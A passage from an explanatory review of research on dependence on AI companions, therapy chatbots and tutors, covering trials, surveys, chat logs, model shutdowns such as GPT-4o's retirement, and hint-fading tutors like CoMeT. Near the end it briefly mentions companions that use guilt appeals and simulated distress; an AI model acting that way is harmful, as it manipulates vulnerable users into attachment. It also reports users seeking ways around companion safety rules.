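Therabot users' symptoms had improved more than those of the waiting-list group after four weeks and after eight. The eight-week result shows that the benefit lasted without reminders, but not whether it would have lasted without Therabot.

Therabot's developers regard continued use as a strength. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night, and treated Therabot almost like a friend. Two users who open it at three in the morning in week seven could have the same symptom score even if one is using a skill she has learned, with a little help, and the other has no other way of getting through the night.

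Hollon's design would distinguish these cases. Researchers could randomly assign half of the people who had improved with Therabot to lose access to it, with human help available. If they relapsed no more often than those who kept it, the benefit would have outlasted their use of the chatbot. If many more of them relapsed, Therabot would be working more like a drug that people have to keep taking. Such a treatment might still be worth having, but patients and doctors should know before starting that the benefit depends on continued use.

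Other trials of generative AI have followed people for even less time. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial that compared a generative version of the chatbot Woebot with a scripted one, lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled the trials of chatbots based on language models and estimated a benefit for depression of 0.41 standard deviations. The 95% interval ran from 0.73 worse to 1.55 better, so even the immediate benefit is uncertain.

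Follow-up is rare for older chatbots too. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* found it in only 5 of 33 studies. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes a review of 18 trials, two of which had a follow-up at three months.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials, mostly of chatbots that followed scripts or had narrow training. Eleven trials reported a follow-up, usually one to three months after the programme ended. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more people with a chatbot improved than people in the comparison groups.

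| | End of programme | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.55 (27 trials) | 0.32 (9 trials) |
| Anxiety | 0.26 (25 trials) | 0.19, could be chance (8 trials) |

Some benefit for depression therefore seems to last for a while, though Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as low. They suspect that the gains shrink because people need to keep practising the techniques, and they suggest automated booster sessions. For anxiety, there may be little benefit to lose. A separate analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found almost none at the end of the programme (0.03 standard deviations).

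Gong and colleagues did not require that people lose access to the chatbot before the follow-up, so, as in the Therabot trial, someone who still used it every evening could count towards the lasting benefit. On average, people used the chatbots on only about 13 days of a four-week programme, so many had probably stopped using them well before any follow-up. Without records of use after the programme, nobody can tell whether the people who stayed well were the ones who had stopped.

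How long a benefit lasts also depends on the problem being treated. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* describes a smoking programme that still had a large effect after a year, while two trials found no consistent reduction in stress up to 12 weeks after an eight-week programme. In a trial on eating problems, the benefit fell from 0.41 standard deviations at 12 weeks to 0.20 at 24 weeks.

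A shrinking advantage over a control group does not necessarily mean that people have relapsed. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had a single session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about the breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The gap had been wider after a week, but both groups kept improving. Among those who answered both follow-up surveys, the chatbot group improved by another 1.5 points and the control group by 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

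The chatbot may just have helped people get over the breakup sooner, with the others catching up later. Depression also often lifts without treatment, so the smaller benefit that Gong and colleagues found at follow-up could have the same explanation. To test this, researchers would need to compare each group's scores at the end of the programme with its scores at follow-up, within the same trials.

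## Surveys, chat logs and accounts of losing a companion

People who have chosen an AI companion and kept it for years rarely take part in trials. Researchers learn about them mainly from surveys, chat logs and the messages they post when a companion changes or disappears. These sources cover far heavier use than the trials do, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### Whether loneliness or the chatbot comes first

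In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each time, people reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In every survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use.

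Repeated surveys let researchers check whether one thing tends to come before the other. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × social chatbot use in January

The number b is a lagged association. If it is positive, then of two people equally isolated in January, the one who used chatbots more tends to be more isolated in May. A second equation swaps the two variables to test whether isolation predicts later chatbot use.

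Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that Folk and Dunn found an association in both directions: people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use then felt more isolated. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk describes both effects as small and about the same size.

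A lagged association does not prove causation. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, something else in people's lives may have led them both to use chatbots more and to feel lonelier. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but they could not account for everything. For this reason, Folk avoids calling the result a "spiral".

The result also depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a stable self-image that a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but the finding on the single question could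 also be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, because that pattern appeared on both measures.

Even within one study, feeling supported by a chatbot can predict both less and more loneliness later. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people, but it failed to reach a solution. The results may therefore partly reflect which students were anxious to begin with.

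### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI users talk to chatbots that play characters, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the platform. An early version of the paper analysed chats that 237 of them had shared. The published version analysed chats from 244, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

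When asked their main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% of users gave companionship. But 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of those who shared chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people for their main purpose therefore misses a lot of companion use. Classifying their chats may overcount it, since someone who writes a romance story with a chatbot is not necessarily looking for a partner.

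People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than other users. The difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. A single survey cannot show that companions made anyone unhappy, although Stanford HAI's headline suggests they did. Users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship, and some of them were probably unhappy before they started using the chatbots.

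*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found the opposite. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. Perhaps AI companions suit isolated older people better than they suit Character.AI's users, whose average age was about 30. But older people who try a chatbot may also be more outgoing than those who don't, which could explain the difference.

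Largely the same team surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year for *Living with AI Companions*. People who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were still heavier users a year later, used them more for companionship and told them more. Among the 331 who had not stopped, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people evidently come to use chatbots for companionship without having looked for it.

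Intensive chatbot use at the start predicted continued intensive use, and people who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, someone who began one standard deviation above average in intensity would end up only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later.

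Heavier users also spent less time with people in person, and once the researchers accounted for this, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if companions displace human contact, but the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot reduced the contact or people with nobody to see turned to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment in which they had ChatGPT users stop using it. This is better evidence of displacement, though few of those users wanted company from ChatGPT.

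Talking to an AI can also lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) with people who each had a difficult conversation ahead. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who talked to the AI about something irrelevant.

### What dependence questionnaires measure

Long surveys often ask about dependence directly, with questions adapted from research on addiction. An influential model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of addiction:

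| Component | What it would mean for an AI companion |
|---|---|
| Salience | The companion dominates the person's thoughts |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to feel better |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it to get the same effect |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with other people, work or sleep |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails |

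A questionnaire has one or more statements for each component, and researchers add up the answers. A statement about withdrawal might read, "I feel restless when I cannot talk to my chatbot."

Critics object that such questionnaires label ordinary enthusiasm as illness. A woman who looks forward to her evening chat, cheers up during it, talks for longer as it gets more interesting and misses it on holiday would score on the first four components without being harmed. In 2021, Liam Satchell and other psychologists made the point with a satirical questionnaire that reworded items from social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends. They could classify 69% of their sample as addicted to their friends. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues raised a similar objection to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in 2025.

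Similar answers can count as good or bad depending on the scale. Zhang and colleagues used an adapted version of the Facebook Intensity Scale to measure how intensively people used Character.AI. On the original scale, agreeing with "I would be sorry if Facebook shut down" counts as a sign of engagement, but a similar answer on an addiction questionnaire could count as withdrawal. This may help explain why people who used Character.AI more intensively had higher wellbeing overall. Stanford HAI reports that intensive users did well if they were proud of their use or found it meaningful, so the scale may have partly measured how much people liked the chatbots.

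Conflict and relapse are stronger evidence of a problem. Someone who has repeatedly tried to stop, or who is losing sleep and friends, has a problem even if she enjoys the conversations. But a contented user and one who cannot stop may get the same total score from different items. Researchers would do better to report the components separately and check the answers against behaviour, for example by asking people to cut down for two weeks and recording whether they do.

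Measuring dependence separately from use also helps. In the Guangzhou survey, people who used AI for company were less lonely, but among them, those who scored higher on emotional dependence were lonelier. The researchers say their measure of dependence still needs validation. If some of its questions are really about having nobody else to turn to, scores would be bound to rise with loneliness.

### What company logs can show

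AI companies can study what people actually type or say instead of relying on their memory. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a study of ChatGPT logs alongside the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the researchers ran automatic classifiers over about three million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users, looking for signs such as seeking support or using pet names. They also surveyed about 4,000 users. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, most people treated ChatGPT as an ordinary tool, and the worrying signs were concentrated among the 10% who spent the most time with it.

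Later analyses suggest that emotional conversations make up a small share of people's use of general assistants. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude were emotional in this broad sense, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people.

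These figures are compatible with the survey finding that a third of UK adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, because the survey counted people, while most of the log figures count messages or conversations. A woman who asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and one piece of advice about her marriage counts as an emotional user in the survey, but only one of her 41 requests counts as emotional in the logs. One company's logs also omit anything she tells another company's chatbot, such as Replika.

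Chat logs never show how people manage without the AI, because every entry comes from a time when they were using it. A student who stops asking for worked solutions may have learned to solve the problems, dropped the course or switched to another company's chatbot, and her log would look the same in each case. A lonely man who stops logging in at night may have made friends or may be lying awake. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to test or survey people after they stop, or link its logs to outside records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study the customer support agents during outages only because the company timed their chats whether or not the AI was working.

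### Companions that changed or disappeared

Sometimes a company takes a companion away from thousands of people at once. Most of the evidence from these shutdowns consists of what people wrote online afterwards, though a shutdown could in principle be a useful natural experiment because users do not choose the date.

In February 2023, Replika removed its erotic roleplay features. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recounts users' complaints that their companions had become "cold" or "lobotomized". Months later, the companion app Soulmate closed, and some users held digital funerals. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes a study by Jaime Banks, who found that users described the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on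 another service, while those who thought it existed only in the app grieved for it as dead.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer evidence of harm from having a companion at all. The study compared Reddit posts by 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. The users came to write more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief, compared with similar people who had posted about ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI.

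But a person's first forum post doesn't show when they started using Replika. The posts used to identify these users began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed the roleplay features, and some people may have joined the forum because they had just lost the companion they knew. The rise in grief could therefore partly reflect the loss of a companion rather than the effect of having one.

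### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-documented loss involved a general assistant. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model, and it did so on 13 February.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business organized around the model. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to claim that users had rights (28% compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that forcing the change on users helped turn their private grievances into a protest. The link between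 complaints about choice and claims of rights may be partly due to wording, since complaining of being denied a choice is already close to claiming a right to one.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. The table shows the main reasons in the 22,879 posts that gave one. A post could count towards two reasons.

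| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history | 11% |

Many people wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than grief for a companion. Some thought it wrote better, as people may prefer an old version of a word processor.

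These posts show what campaigners said, and campaigners are a small and unusual group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who switched to GPT-5 without minding had no reason to use the hashtag. Those who used it were trying to change OpenAI's mind, so they had reason to describe their distress as vividly as they could.

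### How people explain the loss

Users can react to the same update with anything from irritation to devastation. To understand why, Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 posts on the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI, from five Reddit communities about chatbots and AI relationships. They found that reactions varied with how human users considered the companion, whether they thought the loss was final, and whom they held responsible.

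People who blamed the company often believed their companion was still intact behind the new restrictions, so they kept trying to rescue it by copying old conversations into other services or looking for ways around the safety rules. One user who did this again and again wrote of being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the companion itself had permanently changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and mourn it. Those who had treated the AI as a tool mostly complained about the service.

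People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, even when it hurt. One person made strict rules against going back, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement, and relied on other people for support.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further, claiming that these explanations determine how people respond, and they use the idea to design gentler endings for companions. The posts cannot establish that, because heartbroken people may be more likely to call the AI by name and describe it as a partner, in which case the distress shapes the explanation. Someone who asks how to restore a companion has, by definition, not yet given up on it. People who left easily may have had weaker attachments or better friends to begin with.

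Hoping for a reversal is sometimes reasonable. OpenAI's users had seen protest bring GPT-4o back once, so they had some reason to try again in February. Researchers could test whether uncertainty prolongs distress by comparing how long it lasts after a shutdown that a company has clearly declared final and after one that it might reverse.

Online communities can also make companions look better than they are. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. Many members reported benefits such as feeling less lonely and few reported harm, though grief over model updates was a common theme. But posts rank highly when members upvote them, and a community that exists to support AI relationships is unlikely to upvote regrets. People whose use of a companion had ruined their marriage may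 also have left the community before the study.

Even if every post is sincere, grief shows that a person was attached to a companion, not that they have become less able to cope or make friends. People can feel grief even when their lives have improved. One person in the Reddit study had realized with a companion's help that they were transgender, and had found the confidence to come out in real life. They wrote that ending the relationship hurt, but they did it because they no longer wanted to hide in a digital space.

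## Tutors that reduce their help as the learner improves

In most of the studies so far, people lost an AI's help all at once, because an experiment ended or a company retired a model. A tutoring program can instead withdraw its help gradually, if it has a way to determine when a learner is ready for less. Programmers wrote rules for this long before language models, mostly for subjects in which a computer can check each step.

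### Worked steps, mastery estimates and hint ladders

The simplest method starts from a worked example, a problem with its full solution. Suppose an electrical circuit problem takes three steps: find the total resistance, then the current, then the voltage across one component. The first example shows all three steps. The second leaves the last step to the student, the third leaves the last two, and she solves the fourth problem alone.

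Fixed fading removes one step of help per problem, however well the learner is doing. Adaptive fading removes a step only when her answers suggest she can manage without it. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, describe older tutors that could also put a step back when the student's record of correct answers got worse or the program's estimate of her mastery fell.

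A mastery estimate is a running calculation of how likely it is that the student knows a step. One way to get it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the program starts with a 50% chance that she can calculate the current. It assumes that students who know how get it right 90% of the time, and that students who don't know how guess right 20% of the time. After one correct answer:

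chance she knows it = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

A second correct answer raises the estimate to 95%, and the program might then stop showing that step. If she gets the next one wrong, the estimate falls to 72% and the program shows the step again. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If students could guess right half the time, two correct answers would raise the estimate to only 76%.

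Hint ladders adjust the help within a single problem, in levels that run from a vague pointer to something close to the answer. In QUADRATIC, one of the older tutors that Hou and colleagues describe, the level went down after a correct move and up when the student asked for more help. Another, Ecolab, worked the same way with five levels. Both could use correct moves as evidence of understanding, whereas a chatbot has to infer a student's understanding from her messages.

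### Whether fading itself improves results

Brian Belland and colleagues pooled 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017). Students with scaffolding scored on average 0.46 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, enough to move an average student above about two-thirds of that group. The benefit did not detectably differ between software that reduced its help over time, increased it, did both or did neither.

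Two smaller analyses had suggested that the type of fading matters. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found larger benefits in studies without any fading than in studies with fixed fading. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues), which covered 35 studies, found that help adapted to students' performance worked better than fixed fading. Neither pattern held up in the much larger analysis, so both may have been due to chance, though they are plausible because a fixed schedule can take help away from a student who still needs it.

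The null result doesn't prove that fading is useless, because studies with and without fading also differed in their subjects, students and tests, which could hide a real effect. A better study would randomly assign students to the same tutor with fading on or off, then test everyone without the tutor some weeks later. Newer studies of AI don't necessarily do this. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study from 2026, compared personalized prompts with ready-made ones but did not vary how quickly the help faded.

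Help that isn't designed to fade can also improve how learners later perform without it. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which medical students at Jinan University in China revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without ChatGPT. In another trial, dental students at Wuhan University who had ChatGPT as well as instructional videos later did better on an unassisted test of practical skill than students who had only the videos. Students like these may cut back their own use of help because they know they will have to work alone one day. Built-in fading should matter most for learners who would not cut back on their own.

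### How CoMeT decides how much help to give

Hou and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, built a hint ladder into a chatbot tutor called CoMeT. Learners write short Python programs with a chat window alongside. One task is to calculate a bus fare. Children under 13 and people aged 60 or over pay $0.60. Everyone else pays $1.40, plus $0.30 if they travel before 9am or from 5pm. A stored-value card takes $0.20 off.

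Anyone writing this program must first decide details such as whether a trip at exactly 9:00 counts as peak travel. Hou and colleagues call these "decision points" and listed them in advance for each task. CoMeT may write as much of the code as the learner wants, but only after the learner has dealt with the decision points.

CoMeT keeps one record of the decisions the learner has not yet settled and another of the current level of help. Keeping them separate lets CoMeT reduce its help when the learner is making progress on a decision but has not settled it.

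After each message from the learner, CoMeT sets the level of help by a simple rule:

- If the learner made use of the last prompt, which the researchers call take-up, the level returns to 1.
- If CoMeT gave a prompt and the learner did not take it up, the level rises by one.
- Otherwise the level stays the same, for example when the learner asks a simple question that CoMeT can just answer.

At level 1, CoMeT names the decision and points to the part of the task that should settle it. At level 2, it asks again with a more specific hint. At level 3, it works through a similar decision in a smaller problem and asks the learner to apply the same reasoning. If that fails too, CoMeT concedes the point, which means that it makes that one decision itself and explains why. The other decisions stay with the learner. (One version of the instructions in the paper's appendix concedes after two prompts,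 but the main text and results describe three.)

The table follows an invented learner through five messages. She starts with four open decisions in the bus-fare task.

| What the learner does | Decisions still open | What CoMeT does next |
|---|---|---|
| Asks CoMeT to write the plan | 4 | Level 1: asks whether 9:00 is peak, and points to the words "before 9am" |
| Replies that 9:00 is off-peak | 3 | Back to level 1: asks which fare a 13-year-old pays, and points to "under 13" |
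| Says she isn't sure | 3 | Level 2: asks whether someone who is exactly 13 is under 13 |
| Asks again for the finished plan | 3 | Level 3: describes a shop with free delivery above $50, where a $50 order still pays, and asks what that means for age 13 |
| Says she still doesn't know | 2 | Concedes: says 13-year-olds pay the adult fare because 13 is not under 13, then returns to level 1 for the next decision |

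Her second request for the plan counted as another failure to use the help. If it hadn't, she could have returned to the easiest prompts by switching between asking for a hint and asking CoMeT to do the work. If she had worked out the fare after the delivery example, the level would have dropped straight from 3 to 1, whereas a ladder like QUADRATIC's goes down one level at a time.

To judge whether a learner has taken up a prompt, CoMeT first checks her messages and work for patterns that the researchers wrote in advance. If the patterns don't give a clear answer, a language model gives a one-word verdict. If that is also unclear, CoMeT counts a long enough message as take-up. The researchers would rather reduce help too early than keep pressing someone who is working on the problem.

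### What happened when 131 adults used it

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with an unrestricted assistant, which answered and wrote code on request, and a question-only tutor, which almost never gave answers. All three used the same language model. Each of the 131 adults in the analysis did three tasks in one sitting, one with each tutor.

| | CoMeT | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor |
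|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, as rated by learners (1–5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration, as rated by learners (1–5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to do the work | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |

CoMeT took about as much effort as the question-only tutor but was somewhat less frustrating. But when the researchers asked people which tutor was most frustrating, 40 chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor. CoMeT also wrote more code than the assistant that never limited its help, perhaps because its conversations were more than three times as long.

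The researchers reported that CoMeT gave the full answer in 6.1% of sessions, compared with 16.0% for the question-only tutor. Both tutors had the same safety rule, which released help when a learner said they were giving up or had been through too many prompts. Learners may have needed this rule less with CoMeT because they had an easier way forward, either by answering its more specific prompts or by waiting for it to reveal a decision.

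The figure of one in sixteen counts only the sessions in which the safety rule came into effect, so learners didn't necessarily write the program themselves in the other fifteen. CoMeT wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about as many as the unrestricted assistant (0.84) and far more than the question-only tutor (0.19). CoMeT differed from the assistant in asking about the decisions first.

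The trial shows that software can run a fading rule with real learners. It had no later test without AI, so it doesn't show whether they kept more of what they had practised. Learners felt they understood their programs better after using CoMeT than after using the question-only tutor, but such impressions are weak evidence of learning. The analysis also excluded 30 people who did not finish all three tasks, some of whom may have left because a tutor frustrated them.

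Each person used CoMeT for only one task, so the researchers could not see whether anyone needed less help the next time. A tutor for a whole course would have to record what a student managed last week and give her less help at the start of her next problem. Woollaston and colleagues suggest removing prompts according to a student's speed and accuracy across past tasks, and they warn that a student can finish a task without mastering it.

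### When reducing help was a mistake

QUADRATIC could reduce its help after a correct move, but CoMeT often got no clear answer from the learner. Learners resolved the difficulty in their next message after 37% of first prompts, 28% of second prompts and 22% of third prompts. The researchers classified 515 reductions in help, and only 282 of them followed an answer to the tutor's question. Most of the others came after the learner pasted in a plan or program, and the learner may have fixed the problem without discussing it.

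To find out which reductions in help lasted, Hou and colleagues checked whether CoMeT later had to concede the decisions that were still open at each reduction.

| What the learner had just done | Open decisions | Later conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Explained a decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said everything was fine | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked the tutor to do the work | 86 | 33.7% |
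| Wrote about the interface | 51 | 54.9% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |

Reducing help was no safer after a detailed explanation than after a pasted program. Whether the learner was dealing with the right decision mattered more. CoMeT later conceded 28.8% of the open decisions when the message was relevant and 40.3% when it was not, a difference of 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 22.4). For example, a careful paragraph about the card discount does not show that a learner has settled the question about 9:00, but CoMeT might have counted it as take-up because of its length. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend that future tutors check what a message is about rather than how long it is.

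That seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The highest rate in the table comes from only 20 open decisions. There were also about two open decisions for every reduction in help, so some later concessions may have concerned decisions CoMeT had not yet asked about. Learners also may not have understood every decision that CoMeT didn't concede. People who said everything was fine had the lowest rate, but some of them may have stopped talking to the tutor, which left it nothing to concede.

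### Learners who go around the tutor

Gradually reducing a tutor's help can't benefit a student who avoids the tutor. In one study that Hou and colleagues cite, half of 885 students switched off an AI teaching assistant's restrictions when they had the option. In another, pupils whose tutor only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to take part. Other students have used unrestricted chatbots against their course's rules.

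Neagu and colleagues point out that students can ignore a chatbot without social consequences, but would seem rude if they ignored a human tutor's question. They also show a conversation from a university study platform in which the chatbot kept guiding a student but gave the answer when the student demanded it.

Bypassing the tutor can also distort the evidence it uses to decide when to reduce its help. If a student copies two correct answers from another chatbot, a program with the mastery rule described earlier will raise its estimate to 95% and stop showing her a step she has never learned. Students can also cheat by appearing to know too little, saying they don't know until the tutor gives them the answer. Students did something similar with older tutoring programs, clicking through the hints to reach the answer. Supervised tests without AI would give a tutor more reliable evidence,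 but they would interrupt lessons.

Some students bypass a tutor because its help does not suit them. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 157 eighth-graders in South Korea a chatbot that guided them through writing English sentences step by step. It chose among hints, questions and explanations, but the researchers describe no rule for reducing its help over the six weeks. One strong student was confused when she asked for the meaning of "peak" and got a hint instead. Weaker students often answered the chatbot's prompts with "I don't know". In a closely studied group of 15 students, those with low or mid-range scores showed annoyance or confusion about three times as often as the strongest.

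Two to three weeks later, the students wrote about the same topic without AI. The strongest group correctly reproduced 65.8% of the sentences they had built with the chatbot, the middle group 37.8% and the weakest 14.0%. These gaps exaggerate how differently the chatbot affected the groups, because Myung and colleagues had sorted students by their scores on that same essay. But the weakest students had got 86.2% of their sentences grammatically right while they had the chatbot, so students can write a correct sentence with step-by-step help and still fail to reproduce it a few weeks later.

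A tutor that adapted to each student could have given the strong student her translation immediately and offered the weaker ones an example after their first "I don't know". But if it had kept giving them examples whenever they were stuck, they might have learned to wait for the next one. The trial of CoMeT was too short to show whether that happens.

### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

Most students are more likely to use a study mode in a general chatbot than a system like CoMeT. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that guides students with questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving them the answer. It adapts to a student's level by asking questions and drawing on memory from earlier chats. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude a few months earlier, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini soon afterwards. Both are also meant to lead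 users through a problem rather than give them the solution.

A tutor can withhold answers all year without reducing its help, if it asks just as many questions in May as it did in September. In its announcement, OpenAI promises help suited to the student's level but gives no rule for reducing it as she improves, and neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published one. A model that follows general instructions may still give less help to a student who is doing well, but nobody outside the company can check how consistently it does so. Study mode ran on written instructions to the model when it launched, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour.

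Students can also turn study mode off mid-conversation, so a tired student can easily get the answer instead. In May 2026, the option seemed to have disappeared from ChatGPT's menu. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026), OpenAI replied that it still worked if users typed "/study" or "/learn". Students are probably less likely to use study mode if they have to know a command to turn it on.

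OpenAI has since made its learning tools more prominent for younger users. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, says that the company automatically places users in a teen version if it estimates that they are under 18. In October, the company's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced flashcards and more quizzes. Quizzes could do more for learning than another explanation, since recalling something strengthens memory. Quizzes that students take without help could also supply the evidence that a fading rule needs.

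There is little independent evidence on the study modes. Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* reports the impressions of two people, who found the product promising but had reservations about how it would work in practice. The trial of Google's LearnLM in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* also compared tutoring with hints written in advance, but did not compare tutors that gradually reduced their help with tutors that didn't.

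The hint tutor in Turkey, which was similar, avoided the harm caused by the plain chat, but students who used it did no better on the exam than students who used a textbook. Hou and colleagues also describe a programming study in which one group had an unrestricted assistant and another had a tutor that was not allowed to write code. Both groups did better on the task than students without AI, but neither learned more.

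## Design and rules meant to limit dependence on companions and assistants

A tutoring program can reduce its help when a student gets a step right, but a companion app rarely gets such a clear signal. If someone calms herself down on a bad night without opening the app, it has no record of this unless she mentions it later.

Even so, emotional support could in principle fade. For example, a woman who panics before presentations at work might talk to a companion the night before each one. The first time, it talks her through the panic. The next time, it asks what helped before, and a month later it suggests that she try that first and write afterwards about how it went. Cognitive therapy works similarly, and its benefits seem to outlast the treatment. But adjusting help as a tutor does, by giving her more attention when she is upset and less when she copes, could backfire because she might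 learn that being upset gets attention.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

People trying to limit dependence on AI companions may want users to spend less time with them, feel less attached to them, see more of other people, or cope better with their problems. Progress on one aim does not guarantee progress on the others.

The time people spend with an AI companion may not show whether they are better off. A daily limit could halve a man's use and leave him just as lonely. Someone else might learn to handle her panic and still chat every evening because she enjoys it. When ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they saw more of other people, but their mood did not clearly improve. In the trial that varied a chatbot's warmth, people who used colder models were less sad about parting from the chatbot but no better off emotionally or socially.

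De Freitas argues that attachment can benefit people and need not be reduced. He says designers should keep the features that make a companion reliably supportive, remove guilt appeals and simulated distress, and avoid abrupt updates.

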